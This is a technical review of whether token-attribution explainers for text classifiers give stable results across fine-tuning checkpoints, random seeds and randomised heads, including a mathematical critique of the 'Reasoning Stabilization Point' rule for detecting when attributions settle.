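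On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This roughly fits the explanation above, because the formulas in the first pair measure sensitivity and those in the second estimate contributions.

However, disagreement is evidence of error when two explainers are supposed to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, so they should give nearly the same scores if they explain the same output with the same reference. On DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues found average Kendall correlations between them of only 0.04 to 0.18 on the five datasets. Unless a difference in settings is responsible, at least one of them must be a poor approximation. An analyst can only know that two explainers estimate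 the same quantity if both are precisely defined.

### From agreement on scores to agreement on drift

These experiments apply explainers to models at one point in training, so they do not measure whether different explainers show the same change over time. Two explainers can give different attributions at every checkpoint and still show the same drift. For example, if a model's gradients and embeddings stay the same, the plain gradient and gradient×input both show zero drift, even if they rank the words differently.

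Strong agreement at both checkpoints does limit how much the drift can differ. Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores after subtracting their means. Suppose explainer A gives the same scores at two checkpoints, and explainer B has a correlation of $r$ with A both times, where $r$ is not negative. The angle between B's two lists can then be at most twice the angle between A and B. By the double-angle formula, B's two lists have a correlation of at least $2r^2 - 1$, so

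$$\text{drift of B} \le 2(1 - r^2)$$

| Correlation between explainers | Largest possible drift of B when A shows none |
|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.42 |
| 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 0.975 | 0.10 |

The first three correlations are the averages Jukić and colleagues found between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on SST with DistilBERT, SST with the LSTM, and IMDB with the LSTM, in that order. At the DistilBERT level of agreement, one explainer could show no change while the other's scores at the two checkpoints had a correlation of −0.42. This is the worst case, and real explainers may differ much less. But even a correlation of 0.94 allows a noticeable difference in drift.

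The limit may also weaken as training goes on. Jukić and colleagues found less agreement between explainers on sentences that a model had classified correctly at all five epochs than on sentences it had got right only two or three times. For SST, the average Pearson correlations were 0.24 for the first group and 0.36 for the second. They suggest that easy sentences contain so much evidence for the label that small changes hardly affect the output, which leaves gradient-based explainers with little to measure. As more sentences become easy during fine-tuning, explainers that agreed at an early checkpoint may disagree at a later one. To find out whether a drift curve depends on the explainer, an analyst therefore has to compute it with both explainers on the same checkpoints and sentences.

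## Control experiments with random seeds and randomised weights

A drift of 0.3 between two checkpoints means little unless the analyst knows how much attributions vary by chance. One control experiment compares models trained identically except for the random seed, which fixes the order of the training texts, the starting weights of any new layers and other chance elements. The similarity of their attributions for the same input is the seed-to-seed similarity. A second control replaces learned weights with random numbers and compares the attributions before and after. Their similarity shows how much of an attribution comes from the text, the network's structure and the explainer rather than from the weights that were replaced. For comparisons over time, seed-to-seed similarity should ideally be high, and similarity after randomisation should be low.

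### Four encoders and four datasets

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran both controls on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Each is a pretrained encoder, which turns tokens into internal vectors. A small network on top, called the head, turns the vectors into a label. The four datasets contain financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies.

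For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two models whose heads started from different random weights. The two models gave the same label to 88–98% of the test texts. A third model, which they call untrained, was a copy of the first with the head's weights randomised again. They then used Jaccard similarity to compare the top quarter of tokens, including only texts that both models labelled the same way. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations, as percentages.

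| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained model and its copy with a random head | Combinations where the two figures differ by at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

Two randomly chosen quarters of the tokens would have a similarity of about 14. With the plain gradient, randomising the head's weights changed the top tokens about as much as using a new seed did. Only KernelSHAP clearly separated the two cases. Comparing the top tenth of tokens instead of the top quarter hardly changed the counts in the last column.

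Some differences between seeds are large enough to change what a reader would conclude. Two BERT models with different seeds labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. One had "substance", "rather" and "coloring" among its top six tokens, while the other had "heart", "suspense" and the two pieces of "deftly". The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn".

Seed-to-seed similarity also depends on the encoder. For Integrated Gradients, it averaged 40 for RoBERTa and 74 for DistilBERT, so an analyst can't reuse a figure measured on a different model. Zafar and colleagues trained at most the last two layers of each encoder, so the models in each pair shared most of their weights. Models fine-tuned in full might be less alike.

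"Untrained" is a misleading name for the third model, because its encoder kept its learned weights. On film-review sentences, split almost evenly between two labels, BERT with a random head was right only 21% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 50%. The model therefore still separated positive sentences from negative ones, but mostly swapped the labels. The original model was right 87% of the time, so the two can have agreed on at most 34% of the texts. The comparison with random heads therefore rests on a small and probably unusual selection of sentences.

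### Why norms survive a random head

Let $J_i$ be the matrix that describes how the encoder's output responds to small changes in the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$, and let $u$ be the gradient of the final output with respect to the encoder's output. By the chain rule, the gradient at token $i$ and its gradient×input score are

$$G_i = J_i^\top u, \qquad e_i \cdot G_i = (J_i e_i) \cdot u.$$

Randomising the head changes only $u$. If $u$ becomes $-u$, every gradient×input score changes sign, but every norm stays the same. If the components of $u$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

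$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_i \rVert^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert J_i \rVert_F^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[e_i \cdot G_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[(e_i \cdot G_i)^2] = \sigma^2 \lVert J_i e_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert J_i \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. The typical size of a token's score depends on the encoder, while its sign is arbitrary. An explainer that discards signs will therefore go on giving high scores to the tokens that the encoder responds to most strongly, whatever the head does with them.

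Zafar and colleagues used norms for all three gradient-based explainers, while KernelSHAP produces signed scores. Some of KernelSHAP's advantage may therefore come from the signs rather than from the method itself.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, kept the signs of the attributions. They fine-tuned BERT on the same kind of film-review sentences, summed the Integrated Gradients values for each token, and randomised the model layer by layer from the top. The median cosine similarity and the median Spearman correlation with the original scores were both close to zero. The signed correlations varied widely around zero, which makes sense if a random head sometimes points partly in the same direction as the trained one and sometimes partly against it. Zafar and colleagues, who used norms, had found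 a Jaccard similarity of 49 for Integrated Gradients on BERT and this dataset.

### Deleting words from a model with a random head

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether the attributions identify words that influence the model's prediction. They replaced tokens with a placeholder, starting with the highest-scoring one, and recorded what percentage they had to replace before the label changed. A lower percentage is better. The averages below leave out RoBERTa on full film reviews, because its random head seems to have given every text the same label.

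| Order of deletion | Trained | Random head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 48 | 34 |
| SmoothGrad | 46 | 34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43 | 35 |
| KernelSHAP | 27 | 23 |
| Random order | 63 | 43 |

All four explainers did better than random order even when the head was random. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, but that seems too harsh, because a model with a random head still depends on some tokens more than others, and a faithful explainer ought to find them. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a model has learned its task. The score also needs a baseline. The plain gradient needed 14 points fewer with a random head than with a trained one, but random order needed 20 points fewer. Compared with random order, the plain gradient needed 24% fewer deletions on the trained models and 21% fewer on those with random heads.

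These results are based on norms. When Zafar and colleagues used the dot product with the embedding instead, gradient×input needed 62% of tokens on the trained models, the same as with a random order. So the signed scores that react most strongly to randomised weights may be worse at finding decisive words.

### Seeds and tasks with a known answer

Low similarity between seeds could mean that the explainer is noisy, or that the models rely on different words. Reviews often contain several words that support the same label, and two equally accurate models may use different ones. A task with only one useful word rules out the second explanation.

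Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built a classification task from 10,000 ten-word sentences. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and those in the other contained "James". For each version of the task, they fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times with different seeds, selected 100 models of equal accuracy, and explained 80 texts with layer-wise relevance propagation. They then measured the Pearson correlation between each model's attribution and the mean attribution of the other models.

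The correlation was close to 1, and only the name received a high score. Shuffling the words of every sentence slightly lowered the correlation. In another version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models could still learn this rule perfectly, but the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. An explainer that scores only the words present in a text cannot highlight a missing one.

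Correlation with a mean looks better than correlation between two individual models, because averaging removes noise. If every pair of attributions has the correlation $\rho$, one attribution has the following correlation with the mean of $n$ others:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\rho} \quad \text{for large } n$$

A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about 0.5 between two models. An analyst who compared two of these models as if they were checkpoints would report a drift of 0.5, although both solve the task perfectly.

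Even 0.7 may overstate how much the models have in common. No word in these sentences indicates the class, so the correlation should perhaps be near zero. Loncour and colleagues found that average scores were highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, so some of the similarity probably reflects position. Similarly, in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), the attention that Pythia models give to each token agreed at 0.83 on real text and still at 0.60 on random tokens, although the texts were not matched for length.

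An earlier study, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2023), used a more realistic task. It fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, with 200 random seeds to separate news articles from opinion pieces. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6%. For two short news texts, the correlations between different models' relevance scores were 0.15 and 0.39. Among the 50 models with the closest accuracies, they were 0.12 and 0.34, so differences in accuracy do not explain the variation.

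For one correctly classified text, the high attribution scores fell mainly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks with two of the seeds. With a third seed, they fell on the words for "parties", "government" and "European Union". If these had been successive checkpoints of one model, an analyst might have concluded that the model had shifted from using style to using political content.

Loncour and colleagues also compared this news task with one that separates astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts. Stability differed significantly between the two tasks, and they attribute the difference to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the tasks also differed in language, model and text length.

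### High seed-to-seed similarity without faithfulness

Other studies report much higher similarity between seeds. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT from two different initialisations on each of four sentiment datasets. The Pearson correlations between the two models' scores were 0.81 to 0.91 for the plain gradient, 0.82 to 0.91 for gradient×input and 0.79 to 0.89 for relevance propagation. These scores were norms or sums of absolute values, so they had no signs, which probably made them more alike. The models and tasks also differ from those of Bogaert and colleagues, so we can't tell how much of the difference in similarity comes from removing the signs.

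Wu and Ong also tested a method that traces attention weights back through the layers. Its scores had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between initialisations, but deleting the highest-scoring words lowered accuracy only slightly more than deleting random words.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced the explainer ALTI in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. It estimates how much of each token reaches the encoder's final output. They fine-tuned ten BERT models on film-review sentences and compared the attributions from every pair of models by the Jaccard similarity of the top quarter of tokens and by Spearman correlation. The comparison is demanding because the models had also been pretrained with different seeds. ALTI was more consistent than the gradient-based explainers on both measures, and it did well in deletion tests too.

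ALTI scores do not depend on the classification head, so they would all stay the same if an analyst randomised only the head, as Zafar and colleagues did. ALTI could therefore show no drift between two checkpoints that share an encoder but give opposite labels. Its scores may be more similar across seeds partly because differences between heads do not affect them.

Explainers that use random sampling can give different attributions each time they run, even on the same model and text. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran KernelSHAP ten times on the same models and texts, scoring either tokens or whole sentences. For BERT on film reviews, the median Jaccard similarity between runs was 62 points higher for sentences. Since similarity cannot exceed 100, it was at most 38 for tokens in at least half of the reviews. Yet in the earlier study, two different BERT models had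 an average similarity of 68 on the same dataset. One possible explanation is that the earlier study used the same random deletions for both models, which would give their attributions similar errors.

Scoring sentences also made KernelSHAP more consistent between seeds on two of the three datasets, but less consistent on Wikipedia articles. On film reviews, two trained BERT models had identical top quarters of sentences in 53% of cases, but never identical top quarters of tokens. When one model had a random head, the top quarters of sentences did not overlap in 49% of cases, against 8% for tokens. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because two random pairs of sentences from an eight-sentence review do not overlap 54% of the time.

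### The image tests and the role of signs

The dispute over signs began in work on images. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to develop, and attributed the result to two choices in the original analysis.

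One was to include pixels that had to score zero. The images were handwritten digits on a black background and the reference input was also black, so about 80% of the pixels scored exactly zero in any network. These ties raise Spearman correlation. If a fraction $z$ of the scores is zero in both lists and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the expected correlation for long lists is

$$\rho_S = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2},$$

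which is 0.98 for $z = 0.8$.

The same mistake is easy to make with text. Software often pads short sentences to a fixed length with tokens that the model ignores. If a 20-token sentence is padded to 128 tokens and the analyst forgets to remove the padding tokens, two unrelated attributions have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.99. The measured drift would be 0.01 even if the score of every real token had changed.

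The other choice was to take absolute values of the attributions. With absolute values but without the black pixels, the correlation between trained and randomised networks fell only to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly explain the remaining correlation by the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula for Integrated Gradients, which is the same for every network. When they multiplied the images by pure noise, the average correlation between two such products was 0.42. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation between trained and randomised networks fell to zero.

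In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported results with and without signs. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, from the top layer down. When they took absolute values, the Integrated Gradients and gradient×input maps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed; that method discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

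In gradient×input attributions for text, the effect of the input factor depends on how the products are reduced to one score per token. Suppose the gradients are pure noise of equal strength for every token, each embedding has 384 numbers, and the lengths of the embeddings vary by about 20%. If the score is the absolute dot product of gradient and embedding, the log scores of two attributions made from independent noise have a correlation of about 0.03. With the norm of the elementwise products instead, the correlation is above 0.9, because the norm averages the noise over hundreds of dimensions and mostly reflects the length of the embedding. The ranking would then look stable as long as the embeddings did, even if the gradients contained no information.

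### Two objections to randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that changing a model's weights should change its attributions, but they object to ranking explainers by how much the attributions change. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly in such rankings, but their arguments don't depend on that.

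Their first objection is that an explainer that returned random numbers would beat any explainer that reflected the model, because its attributions would show no similarity before and after the weights were randomised. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a common measure of image similarity. They also compared explainers on 1,000 photographs by blurring the regions with the highest attributions. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation were better at identifying regions that mattered to the classifier than the plain gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients were, although their attributions changed less under randomisation. The near-zero correlations that Kokhlikyan and colleagues found for text are therefore encouraging only if the original attributions were informative.

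The other objection is that some similarity should remain after randomisation. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, the layers above can't use it whatever their weights, so a faithful explainer will give that part a low score both before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of units have random weights, and one group's activations are five times as strong as the other's. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

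Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, its logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Transformers also have skip connections in every layer.

This objection applies to the random heads in the text experiments. Those models kept their encoders intact, so a similarity of 69 for the plain gradient doesn't prove that the explainer ignores the model. It is more worrying that attributions from two trained models were no more similar than that. Binder and colleagues recommend using signed scores and treating the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the attributions at all.

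### Drift on absolute values

Dhayalkar's procedure takes absolute values before comparing checkpoints, so much of the similarity may remain even if what the head has learned changes completely. If unrelated heads still produce a correlation of 0.42, as the noise did on handwritten digits, a complete change would give a drift of about 0.58. A measured drift of 0.2 would then be about a third of the drift from a complete change, instead of a fifth. The figure for a given text model could be quite different, but an analyst can measure it by randomising the head of the last checkpoint several times and computing the drift to each copy.

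Keeping the signs removes this floor but makes the comparison more sensitive to noise, so signed drift can be high even when little has changed. If signed and absolute drift disagree, deleting the tokens that cause the disagreement at both checkpoints would help to show which measure better reflects the model's behaviour.

Similarity between seeds is harder to use as a threshold. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history, so their attributions should normally be more alike than those of two separately trained models. Finding that attributions differ less between checkpoints than between seeds is therefore weak evidence of stability. Several seeds are more useful for checking whether the same change appears in all of them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this for attention heads, following nine training runs of Pythia-14M through 154 checkpoints to see whether similar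 heads emerge at similar times.

An analyst could average the attribution scores over seeds at each checkpoint and compare the averages. If the scores of two models at the same checkpoint have a correlation of $\rho$, the averages of two separate groups of $n$ models have a correlation of $n\rho / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$. With the value of 0.15 from the French news text, the correlation between averages is 0.64 for groups of ten and 0.95 for groups of a hundred. Averaging can mislead if some models use punctuation and others use political terms, because the mean describes neither kind of model.

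Shuffled labels offer another control. Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly permuted labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their attributions with those of normally trained models. The absolute Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit. The same control would work for drift. If a text model trained on shuffled labels produces the same falling curve as the real one, the fall is little reason to think the real model has settled on meaningful evidence.

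## Drift curves during fine-tuning and the Reasoning Stabilization Point

Dhayalkar found that attributions stabilised at epoch 3 for both models, both tasks and all three random seeds. But the rule that locates this "Reasoning Stabilization Point" gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which drift falls steadily, so most of the agreement comes from the rule and is not strong evidence of a general pattern.

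### The experiment and the rule

Dhayalkar measured the Spearman drift of gradient×input shares from one epoch to the next for DistilBERT and MiniLM on film-review sentences (SST-2) and question–answer pairs (QNLI). Five checkpoints give four drift values, from $D_2$ (epoch 2 against epoch 1) to $D_5$. The curve does not include the change during the first epoch, which may well be the largest.

The stabilisation point is the first epoch $t$ at which the average of $w$ successive drift values is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

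$$\mathrm{RSP} = \min\Big\{\,t : \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} D_{t+k} \le \tau \Big\}$$

Dhayalkar set $w = 2$ and used the median of the run's own drift values as $\tau$. The stabilization point is meant to identify a checkpoint whose evidence has stopped changing, using little computation and no test data from other sources. Validation accuracy changed only marginally after this point. Dhayalkar considers this consistent with attributions stabilising before accuracy levels off or at the same time.

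Dhayalkar describes low drift over "consecutive epochs", but the formula only requires the average of two drift values to be low, so one of them can be above the threshold. This affects the headline result, as the next calculation shows.

### Why a falling curve gives epoch 3

Suppose the four drift values are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The threshold is their median, 0.15. The average of the first two values is 0.30, which is above the threshold. The average of the second and third is 0.15, which meets it, so the Reasoning Stabilization Point is epoch 3.

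A model that hardly changes might have drift values of 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. The median is 0.055, the first average is 0.07 and the second is 0.055, so the stabilization point is again epoch 3. Even the largest drift in this run is well below the previous run's threshold.

The same thing happens with every falling curve. This follows directly from the definition, though Dhayalkar's paper does not derive it. Suppose the drift falls at every step over a run of $T$ epochs, so that $D_2 > D_3 > \dots > D_T$, and let $m = \lfloor T/2 \rfloor + 1$.

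- If $T$ is odd, there is an even number of drift values, and the median is $(D_m + D_{m+1})/2$. That is also the average of the two values starting at epoch $m$. Every earlier average is higher, so the point is $m$.
- If $T$ is even, the median is the single middle value $D_m$. The average of $D_m$ and $D_{m+1}$ is below it, while the average of $D_{m-1}$ and $D_m$ is above it, so the point is again $m$.

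The point is therefore epoch 3 for a run of 5 epochs, epoch 6 for a run of 10 and epoch 11 for a run of 20. In a five-epoch run, drift at epoch 3 equals the threshold but never falls below it. If both drift values had to be low, as "consecutive epochs" suggests, the point would be epoch 4 for every falling five-epoch curve.

Drift doesn't even have to fall at every step:

| $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | $D_5$ | Median | Stabilisation point |
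|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 3 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.055 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 2 |

In the third row, drift quadruples right after the model has supposedly begun to stabilise. In the last row, the attributions change more in each epoch than in the one before, yet the rule places stabilisation at epoch 2. A five-epoch run gets a stabilisation point for every possible order of four different drift values, so the rule cannot detect a failure to stabilise.

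The result of 3.0 in every run is slightly informative, because four unequal drift values in random order would put the point at epoch 3 only a quarter of the time. In every row of the table, the largest and smallest values add up to more than the two in between. When that is true, the point is epoch 3 exactly when the first value is the largest. The result therefore suggests that attributions changed most between epochs 1 and 2, which is a much weaker finding than all runs stabilising at the same epoch.

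### What the point cannot distinguish

Multiplying every drift value by the same number leaves the Reasoning Stabilization Point unchanged, because the averages and the median change by the same factor. Adding a constant to every value also leaves it unchanged. Noise in the explainer can both scale and shift the values. If both attributions in every comparison have a reliability of 0.6, the attenuation formula turns Pearson drifts of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 into 0.64, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.43. The point is still epoch 3, although the last value now looks high.

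Finding the same stabilization point for two models, or with two explainers, is therefore not evidence of robustness. On the same checkpoints, Gradient×input might produce the first row of the table and Integrated Gradients the second. The stabilization point would then be identical under both explainers, even though only one of them showed much change in the model.

The point also depends on how long training goes on. The threshold is the median of the whole run, so an analyst can't calculate it until training has finished, and it can't be used to decide when to stop. Suppose the drift starts at 0.40 and halves with every epoch, and someone analyses the same run after 5, 10 and 20 epochs:

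| Epochs completed | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.0008 |
| Stabilisation point | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The model at epoch 3 is the same in these analyses. A fixed threshold would avoid the problem and would also allow a run to have no stabilisation point. With a threshold of 0.10, the first row of the earlier table would give epoch 4 and the second would give epoch 2, which seems to describe the two runs better. But the threshold is difficult to justify, and would have to come from control experiments like those with seeds and random heads.

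Epoch 3 may also look more plausible than it should because three epochs is a common length for fine-tuning BERT. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) traces this practice to a recommendation in the original BERT paper and finds that three epochs is often not the best choice. With 1,000 training examples from QNLI, longer training raised average test accuracy from 78.6% to 81.4%.

The drift curve is more informative than the stabilisation point. Its height shows how much the attributions changed under the chosen explainer and measure, and its shape shows whether drift dropped suddenly or declined gradually. Dhayalkar describes a typical curve as collapsing early into a low, stable range. Values of 0.40, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 would fit this description, while 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would be a steady decline without levelling off, yet the stabilisation point is epoch 3 in both cases.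 Even a curve that levels off does not show whether the evidence is any good. In Dhayalkar's planted-cue experiment, the cue's share of the attribution peaked near the stabilisation point.

### A settling rule that can fail

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) used a rule that could have detected settling but found none. The study followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, through 35 checkpoints of its pretraining. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", it identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and measured how many had left this group by a later checkpoint.

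Two features of the design would be useful for token attributions. Wilam measured every group twice at each checkpoint, with separately generated prompts. The two versions differed by about 16% even though the model was the same, which gave a noise level for judging changes over time. Wilam also checked the settling rule by inserting artificial settlings into the real data. The rule detected more than 99% of the abrupt ones and produced no false alarms in 338 unaltered series. (It missed gradual settlings centred on the last part of training, so it can't rule those out.)

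None of the 169 groups settled, even though the model had already learned the basics before this training began. For checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover beyond the noise level fell from 40% to 30%, which was still about twice the noise at the end. If such a series fell at every reading, Dhayalkar's rule would give a stabilisation point halfway through it. A falling curve shows only that change is slowing, so establishing that it has stopped requires a comparison with noise.

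Meanwhile, the model's behaviour hardly changed. At positions where Python's grammar determines the next token, the loss had reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training. So the parts of a model responsible for a task can keep changing long after its performance has levelled off. Token attributions may not behave this way, since different neurons can respond to the same words.

### Smaller steps, smaller drift

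Drift may also fall simply because training changes the parameters less and less. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, prove a bound that connects the two. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of two models, then on average over the inputs $x$

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert \nabla_x f(x;\theta_1) - \nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\rVert_2 \;\le\; L \,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert_2 .$$

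Here $L$ is the average sensitivity of the gradient to changes in the parameters along the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. The bound follows from adding up the small changes in the gradient along that line. It limits the distance between plain gradients, not Spearman drift, and a tiny change can still reorder tokens with nearly equal scores. But if $L$ stays about the same, the gradients of neighbouring checkpoints must become more alike as the distance between their parameters shrinks towards zero.

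According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, typically rises during a short warm-up and then declines linearly until the end of the run. Ignoring the warm-up, the average learning rate in epochs 2 to 5 of a five-epoch run is 70, 50, 30 and 10% of its peak. With optimisers of the Adam family, which are standard for this kind of training, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, as Wilam points out. If drift were proportional to the learning rate, it would fall from each epoch to the next and the stabilisation point would be epoch 3, so the schedule alone could produce Dhayalkar's headline result.

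Pretraining provides some evidence that neighbouring checkpoints become more alike. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) stores checkpoints as compressed differences from their predecessors. Over 143 pairs of Pythia-70M checkpoints, all 1,000 steps apart, the compressed difference shrank from 83.5% to 51.6% of the size of a full checkpoint, saving about five bits per parameter. By Ashok's approximation, which links bits to the logarithm of the update size, the updates became very roughly thirty times smaller relative to the weights.

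Differences were smaller still in one reinforcement-learning run on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, where they compressed to 4.5% of the full size. This may help explain why Tan and colleagues found that attributions shifted most during supervised fine-tuning and less during the final reinforcement-learning stage, although they studied a different OLMo model.

Experiments by Meyer and colleagues on small networks for tabular data support the same conclusion. They trained a model, altered the data slightly, trained another and compared the gradients. Higher learning rates made the gradients less alike, while lower rates and stronger learning-rate decay similarly made them more alike. But parameter distance explained only part of the gradient change. On life-expectancy data, models retrained from scratch ended up more than twice as far from the original in parameter distance as models fine-tuned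 from it (3.50 versus 1.53 units), but their average gradient change was only about a quarter larger (0.150 versus 0.122).

An analyst can check for this effect by plotting drift next to the learning rate or, better, next to the measured distance between the parameters. Applied to the first made-up curve, the check looks like this:

| | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
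| Drift | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average learning rate, as a share of the peak | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drift divided by learning rate | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Drift falls to an eighth of its first value, but relative to the learning rate it is nearly as high in the last epoch as in the first one measured. The attributions changed less mainly because the learning rate fell as training ended, rather than because the model had come to rely on the same evidence consistently. They might well change more again if the learning rate went back up.

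Training at a constant learning rate would be a cleaner but imperfect test. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant for most of its pretraining, yet Wilam found that the parameters in the one layer examined moved less as training went on, because successive steps increasingly cancelled out. On a separate branch where the learning rate decayed, the groups of neurons changed more slowly for all 169 elements. But the mix of training data changed at the same time, so the learning rate may not have been the cause.

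### Would another explainer show the same curve?

Dhayalkar claims stabilisation only for the explainer used. The closest test of how much the choice of explainer matters comes from medical images. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays and compared the heatmaps from epoch 8, when only the top of each network was being trained, with those from epoch 19, after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so corrected mistakes could not account for changes in the heatmaps.

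The two explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both build a heatmap from gradients at a late layer but weight the gradients differently. The table compares the two epochs' heatmaps by the overlap of their highlighted regions (Jaccard similarity) and by Pearson correlation.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
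| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise the overlap figures, where InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last under both explainers, so they exaggerate when they call this a complete reversal. Their correlation figures are stronger evidence that the ranking depends on the method. With LayerCAM, ranking the networks by correlation instead of overlap reverses the order completely, even though the heatmaps are the same. ResNet50V2 becomes the most stable and InceptionV3 the least. So the similarity measure mattered at least as much as the explainer.

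They recommend that any general claim about stability rest on at least two explainers with different mathematical foundations, and that other claims name the explainer they apply to. They also propose reporting the variance of a model's stability score $S_a$ across the set of explainers $A$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} (S_a - \bar S)^2$$

For the overlap scores, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.005 for DenseNet201 and 0.067 for InceptionV3. This is a reasonable summary only if the score can vary. If the score were Dhayalkar's stabilisation point, the variance would be zero whenever all the explainers showed falling drift, and a model would seem perfectly robust however much the curves differed.

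A low variance also wouldn't show that the explainers had detected a real change. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested this on bird photographs in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They assigned the labels at random and then altered the images of one class, for example by adding a watermark, so that a model could become accurate only by using the alteration. As accuracy rose during training, the share of attribution in the altered region should have risen too. It rose consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other explainers and alterations, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. An explainer that misses such a change could show low drift while the model's evidence is being replaced.

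### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Dhayalkar's study, or computed text drift curves for several explainers on the same fine-tuning checkpoints with seed controls. The comparison would not need much computing power. With one model, one task, 500 examples, five checkpoints and three seeds, gradient×input requires 7,500 gradients, and Integrated Gradients with 20 points on each path requires 150,000.

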